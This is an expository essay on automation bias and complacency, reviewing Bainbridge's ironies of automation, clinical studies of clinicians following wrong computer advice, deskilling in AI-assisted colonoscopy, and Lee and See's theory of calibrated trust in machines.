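If people check less as a machine improves, the improvement may not reduce the number of errors that get past them. Assuming a check always finds the error, the share of outputs with an undetected error is the error rate multiplied by the share of outputs that nobody checks.

| Machine's error rate | Outputs checked | Outputs with an undetected error |
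|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 2% |
| 5% | 30% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.95% |

The second machine makes a quarter as many errors as the first, but people leave seven times as many of its outputs unchecked, so more errors get through. The third machine makes a fifth as many errors as the second, while the unchecked share rises only from 70% to 95%, so far fewer errors get through. A better machine can be more dangerous, but only when the unchecked share grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card later made a similar claim about more truthful models.

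This cannot go on indefinitely, because the unchecked share cannot exceed 100%. Once the error rate falls below 2%, fewer errors must get through than with the first machine, even if nobody checks anything.

A better machine can have a lower rate of undetected errors and still let more through in total if people use it more. If an office uses 1,000 outputs from the first machine, 20 errors go undetected. If it uses 10,000 from the third, 95 do. Whether that is worse depends on what the office would have done with the other 9,000 pieces of work, since people make mistakes too.

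The figures also depend on the assumptions that all errors are alike and that people choose what to check at random. A sensible assistant checks the citations that look odd, which should catch more errors for the same effort. But a better machine's remaining errors may be the ones that don't look odd. The experiments on complacency don't show which effect is larger, and they aren't the source of the checking rates in the table.

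### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The assumption that a check always finds the error is the most doubtful, because checking takes skill. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation erodes the skills people need to supervise it. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong.

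Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the ability to judge how large an adjustment to make and when. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a novice again. If the process then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction was clumsy. They also usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which takes more skill than normal.

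Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills under manual control, and that later generations would lack them. An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this, but someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time.

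Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Thackray and Touchstone's students did better: three-quarters of the aided group still caught the conflict the aid had missed near the end of two hours. But something happened on their screens about every three minutes, much more often than in a quiet control room. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

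A harder problem arises when the computer makes better decisions than the operator, which may be why the plant installed it. The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve the computer's. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible. That is too strong when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a court case exists, but it fits many decisions about running a plant.

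Bainbridge's suggested remedies for preserving operators' skill included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. Intermittent manual control also helped in the monitoring experiments, though the aim there was to restore attention. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators need to practise general strategies for solving problems as well as set responses.

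Most of this is argument supported by scattered studies, and Bainbridge did not measure how quickly skills fade under automation. Medical researchers have since measured skill loss in clinicians. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument through case studies in three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Researchers who choose case studies to look for ironies are likely to find some, so this is modest support. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the idea to human factors engineering in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that the field's standard solutions, including training and more automation, can also make a problem worse.

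Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice as part of their normal work, but operators of a system that hardly ever needs them get practice only if their employer arranges it.

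## Clinical studies of automation bias

Clinicians often form a judgement before they see a computer's advice. A doctor reads the patient's history, settles on a diagnosis, consults the computer, and then keeps or changes the diagnosis. The cockpit experiments did not record a first opinion, so they don't show what Skitka's students would have done without the wrong instructions they followed.

Medical researchers can ask clinicians for an answer before and after they see an aid's advice, and count the *harmful switches*, in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one. This comes closer to measuring harm than counting how often clinicians follow wrong advice, because some of them would have made the same mistake without it. But the method only works for aids that clinicians consult after reaching a decision. When software marks a scan or interrupts a prescription, the clinician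 is usually still deciding, so researchers compare clinicians who have the aid with clinicians who don't.

### Right answers changed to wrong ones

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) describes a 2005 study by Westbrook in which clinicians answered questions before and after using a computer system. They got 29% right before using it and 50% right afterwards. In 7% of cases, they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

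| Per 100 answers | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 22 | 7 | 29 |
| Wrong before | 28 | 43 | 71 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The clinicians corrected four answers for every one they changed from right to wrong, so the system was clearly worth using. But only 29 in 100 answers were right to begin with, and the clinicians changed seven of those, about a quarter, to wrong ones. Clinicians who got 90% right on their own would have far more right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct, so the same system might not help them at all.

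Goddard found three other studies with similar designs. In one, 12% of cases changed from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. In the other two, 8% and 11% of cases changed from right to wrong. Goddard later ran an experiment in which general practitioners chose drugs for fictional patients, and 5.2% of cases changed from right to wrong, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019).

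Goddard's four studies have no comparison group, and people sometimes change their minds without any advice. In a British mammography trial, the same professionals judged the same films twice, at least a week apart, once with computer prompts and once without. About 28% of their decisions differed between the two readings, and some of that difference must be ordinary inconsistency. People are probably more consistent over a few minutes than over a week, but some of the harmful switches in Goddard's studies may still have had little to do with the computer.

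### A 26% higher risk when the aid is wrong

Goddard's thesis includes the full version of a systematic review that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published in 2012. They started with 13,821 papers and kept 74, of which 30 were about health care and 26 about aviation. They pooled four high-quality health-care studies with similar methods. When the decision aid was wrong, people who had it were 1.26 times as likely to make the wrong decision as people who did not (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

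In the pooled data, 54% of decisions were wrong with the faulty aid and 42% were wrong without it. The aid added roughly 12 errors per 100 decisions, and most of the errors made with it would probably have happened anyway. The 26% figure is therefore not the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow. Cases that are difficult for computers tend to be difficult for people too, so a simple count of "wrong advice followed" can greatly exaggerate the computer's influence.

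Three of the four studies were about reading electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The fourth compared how well nurses spotted errors in computer-generated and handwritten drug orders. It fits less well because the computer was not advising the nurses. Goddard also notes that few of the studies in the review set out to measure automation bias, and that the studies rarely stated how reliable the aid was.

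Some evidence suggests that such errors affect patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received drugs they did not need in 10%.

### Computer prompts in mammography

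The British mammography trial tested software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Fifty professionals read 180 cases, including 60 cancers, with and without these prompts. The prompts made no significant difference to the readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled for further tests) or specificity (the share of healthy women they did not recall).

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) looked more closely at what happens when the software misses a cancer. They put together 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers from the trial saw these cases with the prompts and recalled 52% of the cancers. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, but this result was so poor that they asked 19 other readers to look at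 the same films without prompts, and those readers recalled 68%.

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. With those six excluded, the gap was largest for cancers on films the software had not marked. Readers with the software recalled 33% of these cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%. When the software had marked the wrong area, the figures were 55% and 67%.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they only thought of the second group after seeing the first one's results. The group with prompts had twice as many radiologists, so its lower score is unlikely to be due to a lack of qualifications. A bigger limitation is that the software missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about 30% in the trial, and the researchers deliberately disguised the change. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a familiar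 tool suddenly becomes much worse, which may be rare in practice.

The readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something odd and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Dismissing it for that reason would be a misuse of the tool, which was designed to draw attention to suspicious areas, not to judge them. It would also be understandable, because in an earlier evaluation the software placed about two marks on each case, so most marks were false alarms and the absence of marks was fairly good evidence that a film was normal.

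In a later paper, the same research group asked whether the trial's average had hidden opposite effects. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, started from a simple identity:

change in sensitivity = share of decisions aided − share of decisions hindered

A decision is aided if the reader recalled the cancer only with the prompts, and hindered if the reader recalled it only without them. If the prompts aid five decisions in 100 and hinder another five, the average stays the same, although ten decisions have changed.

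They then estimated how the effect depended on the difficulty of the cancer and the skill of the reader. They measured skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who is always right. Prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most skilled readers on the 15 harder cancers.

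The second figure rests on only about 90 decisions, of which a net of roughly 13 changed for the worse. The first rests on nearly 2,000 decisions and amounts to about 30 extra cancers recalled. Povyakalo and colleagues also chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the effects were, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some of the six best readers may have been lucky in the session without prompts, in which case their scores would have fallen the second time whatever the software did. The researchers considered this and thought it unlikely to matter much. The claim that prompts harm the best readers still needs a test on new readers, but a zero average can hide both help and harm whether or not that claim holds.

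### Radiologists who believed an AI was advising them

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists responded to advice they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The simulated AI gave correct suggestions for the first ten mammograms, to establish its credibility, and wrong ones for 12 of the remaining 40.

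| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of the mammograms wrong.

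The table compares right advice with wrong advice, but does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly without help, for example, the 60-point gap would reflect both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. The experiment is strong evidence that suggestions greatly influence radiologists, but much weaker evidence about how much harm a real product would do, partly because users might soon lose confidence in a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

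Other experiments found similar effects with other kinds of images. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. Skitka's students likewise followed most of the wrong instructions from an aid whose reliability they underestimated, so low expectations of a tool evidently don't protect people very well from its errors.

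### How hard the advice is to check

A radiologist reading one scan has no competing tasks, so the complacency experiments don't explain automation bias in radiology. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and rated how complex it was to verify the automation's output in each task. When automation bias occurred in single tasks, the tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and verification was complex.

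A single task may have been enough in these studies, but not in Thackray and Touchstone's, because checking was harder. Thackray and Touchstone's students only had to compare two altitudes, while checking a suggested diagnosis may mean working through the whole case again. Having several tasks could then be just one thing that makes checking difficult.

But the evidence is indirect. Diagnosis differs from monitoring in many ways besides the difficulty of checking, and few of the 40 studies reported whether errors were significantly more common than in a control condition. Lyell and Coiera stated their conclusion in terms of *cognitive load*, the mental effort that a decision demands, which is related to the difficulty of checking but not the same.

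Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested automation bias more directly in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. In their study, 120 medical students in their last two years prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated computer system. Each patient's list included one medicine that was unsafe for that patient. For some patients, the system correctly warned about it. For others, it missed the unsafe medicine and warned against a safe one instead, and for the rest it gave no alerts. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them in a built-in drug reference.

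| Share of cases | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the unsafe prescription | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Student left out a safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Lyell and colleagues report 58.8% fewer prescribing errors of all kinds with correct alerts and 86.6% more with wrong ones. These totals seem to come from slightly different numbers of cases, so the rates in the table are a better guide.

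The harder cases had eight medicines instead of three and nearly three times as much information, but they did not produce significantly more automation bias. Interrupting the students with a dose calculation did not significantly increase it either. These results count less against Lyell and Coiera's argument than they seem to at first, because a student who doubted an alert only had to look up one medicine, however long the list was. The experiment therefore varied the amount of work much more than the difficulty of checking each alert.

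A second analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed unsafe prescriptions experienced lower cognitive load than those who caught them. This counts against the idea that overloaded people are the ones who defer to the machine. The result makes more sense if some students put in less effort and so felt less strain.

The log of what the students looked up supports that reading. According to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), they spent 34% of their time in the drug reference when they had no alerts, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with wrong ones. Students who didn't open the relevant entry made more errors, but 45.9% of those who opened the entry contradicting a false alert still followed the alert.

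Failing to look is therefore only part of the problem, contrary to what Skitka concluded from the written scenarios. Some students presumably skimmed the entry or misunderstood it. Others may have preferred to leave out a medicine when in doubt, much as Skitka's students sided with whichever source called for action. Even when there were no alerts to mislead them, many students missed an unsafe medicine after opening the right entry. They may still have been learning to read a drug reference well.

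### Experience, time pressure and the placing of advice

Dratsch's results suggest that experience protects people, while Povyakalo's suggest that the best readers have the most to lose. These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because Povyakalo and colleagues measured skill in the trial, not years of practice. The best readers also had more correct decisions that the software could turn into errors. On the harder cancers, the six best readers recalled 40% without prompts, while the less skilled readers recalled only 29%.

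Goddard's review found that inexperienced people were generally more prone to automation bias but also gained the most from the aids. A hospital that withheld an aid from its junior doctors to protect them from bias might well make their decisions worse. However, one study in the review found that people who were more familiar with the aid itself monitored it less well.

There is little evidence on time pressure, though people often blame it for automation bias. Goddard cites one study suggesting that people under high time pressure rely more on an aid, and several suggesting that a higher workload has a similar effect. But in another study, performance improved on harder trials, perhaps because people looked more closely. The prescribing experiment had interruptions but no deadline. It is reasonable to expect hurried clinicians to check less, but these studies don't provide a good estimate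 of how much less.

The placement of advice had a clearer effect in one experiment, a 2003 study by Berner, in which clinicians were more likely to adopt wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently. But if advice is less prominent, people may also overlook it when it is right. Goddard describes two other approaches that might avoid this. One is to show a confidence level for each piece of advice instead of one figure for the whole system. The other is to present information without a recommendation, so that the person still has to decide what to do. For example, a drug system might show that a patient's kidney function is low without recommending that the doctor cancel the prescription.

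### Errors prevented and errors caused

An aid can cause new errors and still improve care on average. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts reduced missed unsafe prescriptions from 49% to 8%, and wrong alerts raised them to 78%. If the students' behavior did not change with the alerts' error rate, the alerts would reduce missed unsafe prescriptions overall as long as fewer than about 59% of cases had wrong alerts.

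The break-even point is much lower for safe medicines that students wrongly left out. For these, the system does net harm once it is wrong in about 4% of cases. Students without alerts rarely made this mistake, so correct alerts hardly helped, while wrong alerts made it common. If leaving out a safe medicine and prescribing an unsafe one count equally, the break-even point is about 33%, but the two errors are not equally bad. The unsafe medicines included one that could have been lethal, though leaving out a medicine the patient needs can also be dangerous.

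These thresholds depend heavily on the experiment's design. Every patient's list contained an unsafe medicine, whereas most real prescriptions are fine, so a real system has fewer chances to help and many more to raise a false alarm. Real clinicians also frequently override alerts, which would protect them from false alarms but can turn into the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described.

Studies of newer AI mostly report better overall accuracy. In the 2025 study *Enhancing knee MRI bone marrow lesion detection with artificial intelligence*, AI helped radiologists find more lesions in less time. The software's developer funded the study and employed several of its authors. Automation bias can still occur when average performance improves. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved readers' overall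 performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade-off, unless mistakes on hard cases do the most harm.

AI can also raise detection rates without a proven benefit to patients. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, found consistent evidence from randomised trials that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas, the main kind of polyp that can become cancerous. But many of the extra finds are tiny, and doctors using AI also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps. According to the review, removing these may add cost and anxiety without preventing cancer. No study has yet followed patients long enough to show whether AI reduces deaths.

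### Detection after doctors grow used to AI

None of these comparisons show what happens when the aid is switched off. A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues provided some of the first figures for AI in medicine on the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. It compared experienced doctors' colonoscopies *without* AI before and after their clinics introduced it for other examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth.

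The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The mix of patients is an obvious possibility, because detection rates depend heavily on who is examined. In a later Norwegian trial, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer, but in 30% of those who came with symptoms. At those rates, a six-point drop would require about 22 in every 100 patients to be in the second group instead of the first. That would be a big change, although several smaller changes could together have the same effect.

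Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have fallen into the habit of looking less carefully rather than lost any skill. They may have done so because they had software to help them on other days. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they used AI. Such a habit might disappear much faster than a lost skill would come back.

The Norwegian trial is the best evidence so far on whether using AI erodes doctors' skills. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For the six experienced doctors,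 the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

A fall as large as the Polish one would correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.73. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.76 to 1.12, which narrowly excludes 0.73, so the trial is evidence against a lasting loss of that size. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better, which looks more like chance than a general decline.

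Both results may be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI for other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the doctors had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. But most clinics that adopt AI presumably intend to keep it, so the Polish situation is the relevant one for them. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they were largely ignoring the software, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

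The early evidence from colonoscopy does not support Bainbridge's concern about later generations. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI did better in later independent work than those who had trained without it. Six doctors are far too few to settle the matter, and the ones who trained with AI may have differed in other ways. But software that points out a missed polyp also shows the trainee what polyps look like, and Bainbridge's plant operators got no such lesson from watching a process run smoothly.

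## Lee and See's account of calibrated trust

The clinical experiments mostly recorded what people did with a computer's advice, and seldom what they thought of the computer. John Lee and Katrina See focused on that opinion in their 2004 review. They explain what it means to trust a machine the right amount, how people come to trust one, and why their trust often doesn't match what the machine can do. According to *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024), Lee and See's definition of trust is one of the two that AI researchers cite most often.

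Many of Lee and See's ideas are older. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces calibrated trust to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir, who modelled how people come to trust decision aids. Lee and Neville Moray then measured trust in the laboratory. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, either by hand or with three automatic controllers. The experimenters introduced faults, and the participants rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and See combined this work with a large literature on trust between people.

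### From belief to reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The person must be unsure of the outcome and have something to lose. A legal assistant who will look up every case on a list supplied by a model, for example, hardly needs to trust the model.

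Other researchers had used "trust" for a willingness to take a risk, or even for the act of taking it. Lee and See kept these apart with a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. In the legal example, the chain might run as follows:

- Belief: the model's last 20 citations were all genuine.
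- Attitude: the assistant trusts the model to find good cases for this brief.
- Intention: the assistant plans to use the model's list.
- Behaviour: the assistant pastes the list into the brief.

Trust does not guarantee reliance, because other factors also affect each step. An assistant who trusts the model may still plan to search by hand because the stakes are high or they trust their own research more.

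The other popular definition, from Roger Mayer and colleagues in 1995, describes trust as a *willingness* to be vulnerable, which is an intention. Wisniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a driver who claims to trust a navigation system in rush hour but then takes the usual road. The driver may well trust the system by Lee and See's definition, but not by Mayer's. Either definition is workable, but problems arise when one researcher asks drivers what they think, another observes where they drive, and both publish the result as a measurement of trust.

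### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. *Overtrust* lies above the diagonal and can lead to misuse, while *distrust* lies below it and can lead to disuse.

A single overall level of trust can hide large errors. Suppose a user trusts a language model at 85 out of 100 for everything, and the model's true performance varies by task. (The figures are invented.)

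| Task | Model is right | User's trust | Trust minus capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 97% | 85 | −12 |
| Drafts | 90% | 85 | −5 |
| Case citations | 68% | 85 | +17 |
| Average | 85% | 85 | 0 |

The user's trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but the user expects 15 bad citations in 100 and gets 32, and errors in citations are the most likely to lead to a judge's order. The user probably also checks the summaries more than necessary.

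Lee and See would say that this user's trust lacks *functional specificity*, meaning it doesn't vary with what the machine is doing. A general warning would not solve the problem, because the user needs to learn that the citations are less reliable than the summaries. If the warning lowered the user's trust to 68 for both tasks, that would be right for the citations but 29 points too low for the summaries.

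The average also depends on what the user asks for. If 80% of requests are for summaries, 10% for drafts and 10% for citations, the model is right about 93% of the time. A user who learned to trust it at that rate would overtrust its citations by 25 percentage points. Someone who uses a model mostly for easy work may therefore be the most likely to overtrust it on hard tasks.

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Lee and See took the term from Marvin Cohen and colleagues. Suppose a second user trusts the model at 88 for summaries, 86 for drafts and 81 for citations. This user ranks the tasks correctly and has the right average, but their trust varies by only 7 points while the model's capability varies by 29. A third user, at 87, 80 and 58, has excellent resolution but poor calibration, because every figure is 10 points too low.

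Trust can also vary too little over time. Trust with high *temporal specificity* follows the machine's capability from moment to moment. If a legal research tool loses its connection to a case database for an afternoon, a user with high temporal specificity trusts its citations less that afternoon, while a user with low temporal specificity would trust them less only if the tool became permanently worse.

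The evidence on whether people naturally make such distinctions is mixed. Lee and See cite experiments by Muir, Lee and Moray in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar, independent ones. But *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 studies by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), describes an experiment in which one inaccurate system led people to trust similar independent systems less and check them more. The plant's operators worked with clearly separate controllers, whereas a chat window looks the same whether the user asks for a summary or a citation, which makes it harder to tell the functions apart.

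### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds that Lee and Moray identified in 1992. *Performance* is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as they intended.

The legal assistant could trust the model because its earlier citations were accurate (performance), because it searches a database of real cases before answering (process), or because a company sells it for legal research (purpose). None of these guarantees the others, so a product built for lawyers may still invent cases, and a general chatbot may cite a famous line of precedents correctly.

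People also infer one basis of trust from another. An operator who has watched a machine perform well may guess that its methods are sound, and someone who knows its purpose may guess how well it will perform. The Indiana lawyer Ramirez may have extended trust from drafting agreements to finding cases in a similar way.

Research on trust between people suggests that trust that rests on several bases is more robust than trust that rests on one. A user who trusts a tool only because its results have been good has little reason to keep trusting it after a bad one. Someone who also knows how the tool works may be able to explain the failure and keep using it for everything else.

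Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order as trust between romantic partners, from predictability to dependability to faith. In a later experiment, Muir and Moray found nearly the reverse. Operators had read a description of what the automation was for, and they started with faith in it before they had seen it work. Lee and See conclude that the three bases of trust are different kinds of information, which can arrive in any order. New users often see a product's advertising before they use it, so starting with faith is probably common.

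The comparison with human trust is weakest for purpose. Trust between people depends heavily on loyalty and goodwill, but Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own, so they treat purpose as the designers' intentions. This works well for a pump controller but less well when people attribute motives to the machine itself, which Lee and See expected to happen more as machines became more sophisticated and began to talk.

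### Three routes to trust

People can take in the same information in different ways. On the *analytic* route, they reason from the evidence. The assistant might count how many of the model's citations were genuine, estimate how much harm a bad one would do, and decide how much to trust the next. Lee and See regard this as a good standard for how much trust is reasonable, but they think it poorly describes what people do, since even experts seldom make such calculations.

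The *analogical* route requires less effort. People judge a machine by the category it belongs to, by rules, or by what others say about it. In the same way, they trust an engineer they have never met because engineers are trained and regulated. Reputation can outweigh experience. People usually respond more slowly to an alarm that is often false, but in one experiment, gossip that understated how often the alarm was false counteracted this effect.

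Judging a system by its category is efficient, but it misleads when the category is wrong. A lawyer who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine, for example, would infer that any case it returns must exist.

On the *affective* route, trust comes from feeling. Lee and See consider this the most important route, and think that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse. They quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sounds, its smell and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable losing these cues when computers were introduced. The new instruments may have been more accurate, but the operator's confidence had depended on those cues.

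The evidence for this ranking is mostly indirect. Lee and See rely on studies of patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes, who could still reason but made poor choices in a gambling game. Healthy players began to avoid the risky options before they could explain why. These studies support the claim that emotion guides decisions under uncertainty, but they do not show that emotion outweighs analysis when someone decides whether to believe a computer. Lee and See also acknowledge that little work had addressed how a machine's interface affects people's feelings.

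### The inertia of trust

Trust takes time to catch up with a change in the machine. In Lee's first experiment, the effect of a fault was spread over several trials, and trust was also slow to recover after the fault had gone. Lee and See describe the pattern as exponential, with the largest change straight after the fault and smaller ones later. A simple version is:

new trust = old trust + 0.3 × (capability − old trust)

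Suppose that each time a person uses a machine, their trust moves 30% of the way toward the machine's actual capability. The 30% is an invented figure, and real people vary. If trust and capability are both at 95 and an update lowers the machine's capability to 60, trust falls to 84.5, 77.2 and 72.0 over the next three uses. The person still overtrusts the machine by 12 points, and it takes six uses in total for the gap to fall below 5.

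The formula assumes that people see the machine's true capability, but in practice they judge it by the errors they notice. If capability is 60% and a person catches only half the errors, the machine appears to be right 80% of the time, and trust will settle near 80% however long the person uses it. People who check less because they trust the machine, as in the complacency experiments, also notice fewer of the errors that could lower their trust.

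Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that trust falls more steeply when reliability drops than it rises when reliability improves. They cite an experiment in which people whose system fell from perfect to 80% reliability rated it lower than did people whose system had been 80% reliable all along. Inertia alone would have kept the first group's ratings above the second's, so disappointment seems to have a separate effect.

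The kind of fault also affects trust. In the plant experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error, which is sensible, since an operator can correct for a gauge that always reads ten degrees too high. People even rely on faulty automation if they already know about the fault. Lee and See therefore reject the idea of a single reliability level below which trust collapses. Estimates of that level ranged from 60% to 90%, depending on the system.

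Lee and See report that a time-series model of trust accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in reliance on the automation, both between operators and over time. This is a very good fit for a psychological model, but trust was not the only factor in it. Lee's dissertation, which gives the range as 60.9% to 86.5%, states that the model combined trust with self-confidence and each person's bias for or against automation. Time-series models also normally use people's earlier behaviour to predict their later behaviour, so some of the fit may come from people's tendency to keep using a controller they are already using.

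The model did fit the results of another experiment with different faults. This is strong evidence that trust and self-confidence together track reliance in one simulated plant, but it doesn't show that trust alone explains most of people's reliance on machines.

### Why distrust can last

Lee and See describe a feedback loop between trust and reliance. Trust changes how much a person relies on a machine, reliance changes what they observe about it, and those observations change their trust. Someone who distrusts a machine is unlikely to use it, so they learn little about what it can do and their distrust has little chance to fade.

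Small differences at the start can therefore grow. Suppose two assistants use a model only when they trust it more than their own research, which both rate at 50. The model is right 90% of the time. One assistant starts with trust of 55, which by the formula above rises to 65.5 after one use and 72.9 after two. The other starts at 45 and never uses the model, so that assistant's trust stays at 45. After a month they disagree strongly about the same tool, though neither has made an error of reasoning.

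The loop is strongest when people can observe the machine only by relying on it. An operator who runs a pump by hand can't see how the automatic controller would perform, which may be why trust in Lee and Moray's experiments did not fully recover when the automation improved. A system that highlights possible targets on a display is easier to judge, because the operator can look at its suggestions without following them. A list of court cases is more like the highlighted targets, because the assistant can ask for the list and look up every case without filing any of them.

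High expectations can also start the loop. Lee and See cite research in which people who expected automation to be perfect stopped using it once they found that it wasn't. Overselling a product may therefore lead some users to trust it too much and others to stop using it.

### Designing for appropriate trust

Lee and See's main advice to designers is to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. They recommend showing the machine's past performance and how that performance depends on the situation. They also advise designers to explain what the machine is for, show intermediate results that people can follow, and simplify how it works where possible. They recommend that training cover the machine's expected reliability as well as how to operate it.

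In the earlier example, the most useful display would show the model's record on case citations and on summaries separately. A single accuracy figure of 85%, though true, would not help the user judge how much to trust the model on each task.

Lee and See also distinguish *trustworthy* automation, which performs well, from *trustable* automation, which people can learn to trust the right amount. A very capable machine may work in a way that nobody can follow. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable machine might sometimes be better, because people would know when to rely on it. This is plausible if the loss of capability is small, but they do not work out how small it would have to be.

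Lee and See warn that trust often depends on surface features with no obvious link to capability, which is the part of their account most relevant to conversational software. In a survey of over 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as quick responses, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Lee and See add that designing a computer as a conversational partner could lead people to attribute human characteristics to it and expect too much of it.

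Surface features can be useful if they carry real information. When one experiment used brightness to show how reliable each source was, people gave more weight to the reliable sources. Polish is dangerous when it stays the same whether the answer is right or wrong, as the fluent prose in a language model's reply probably does.

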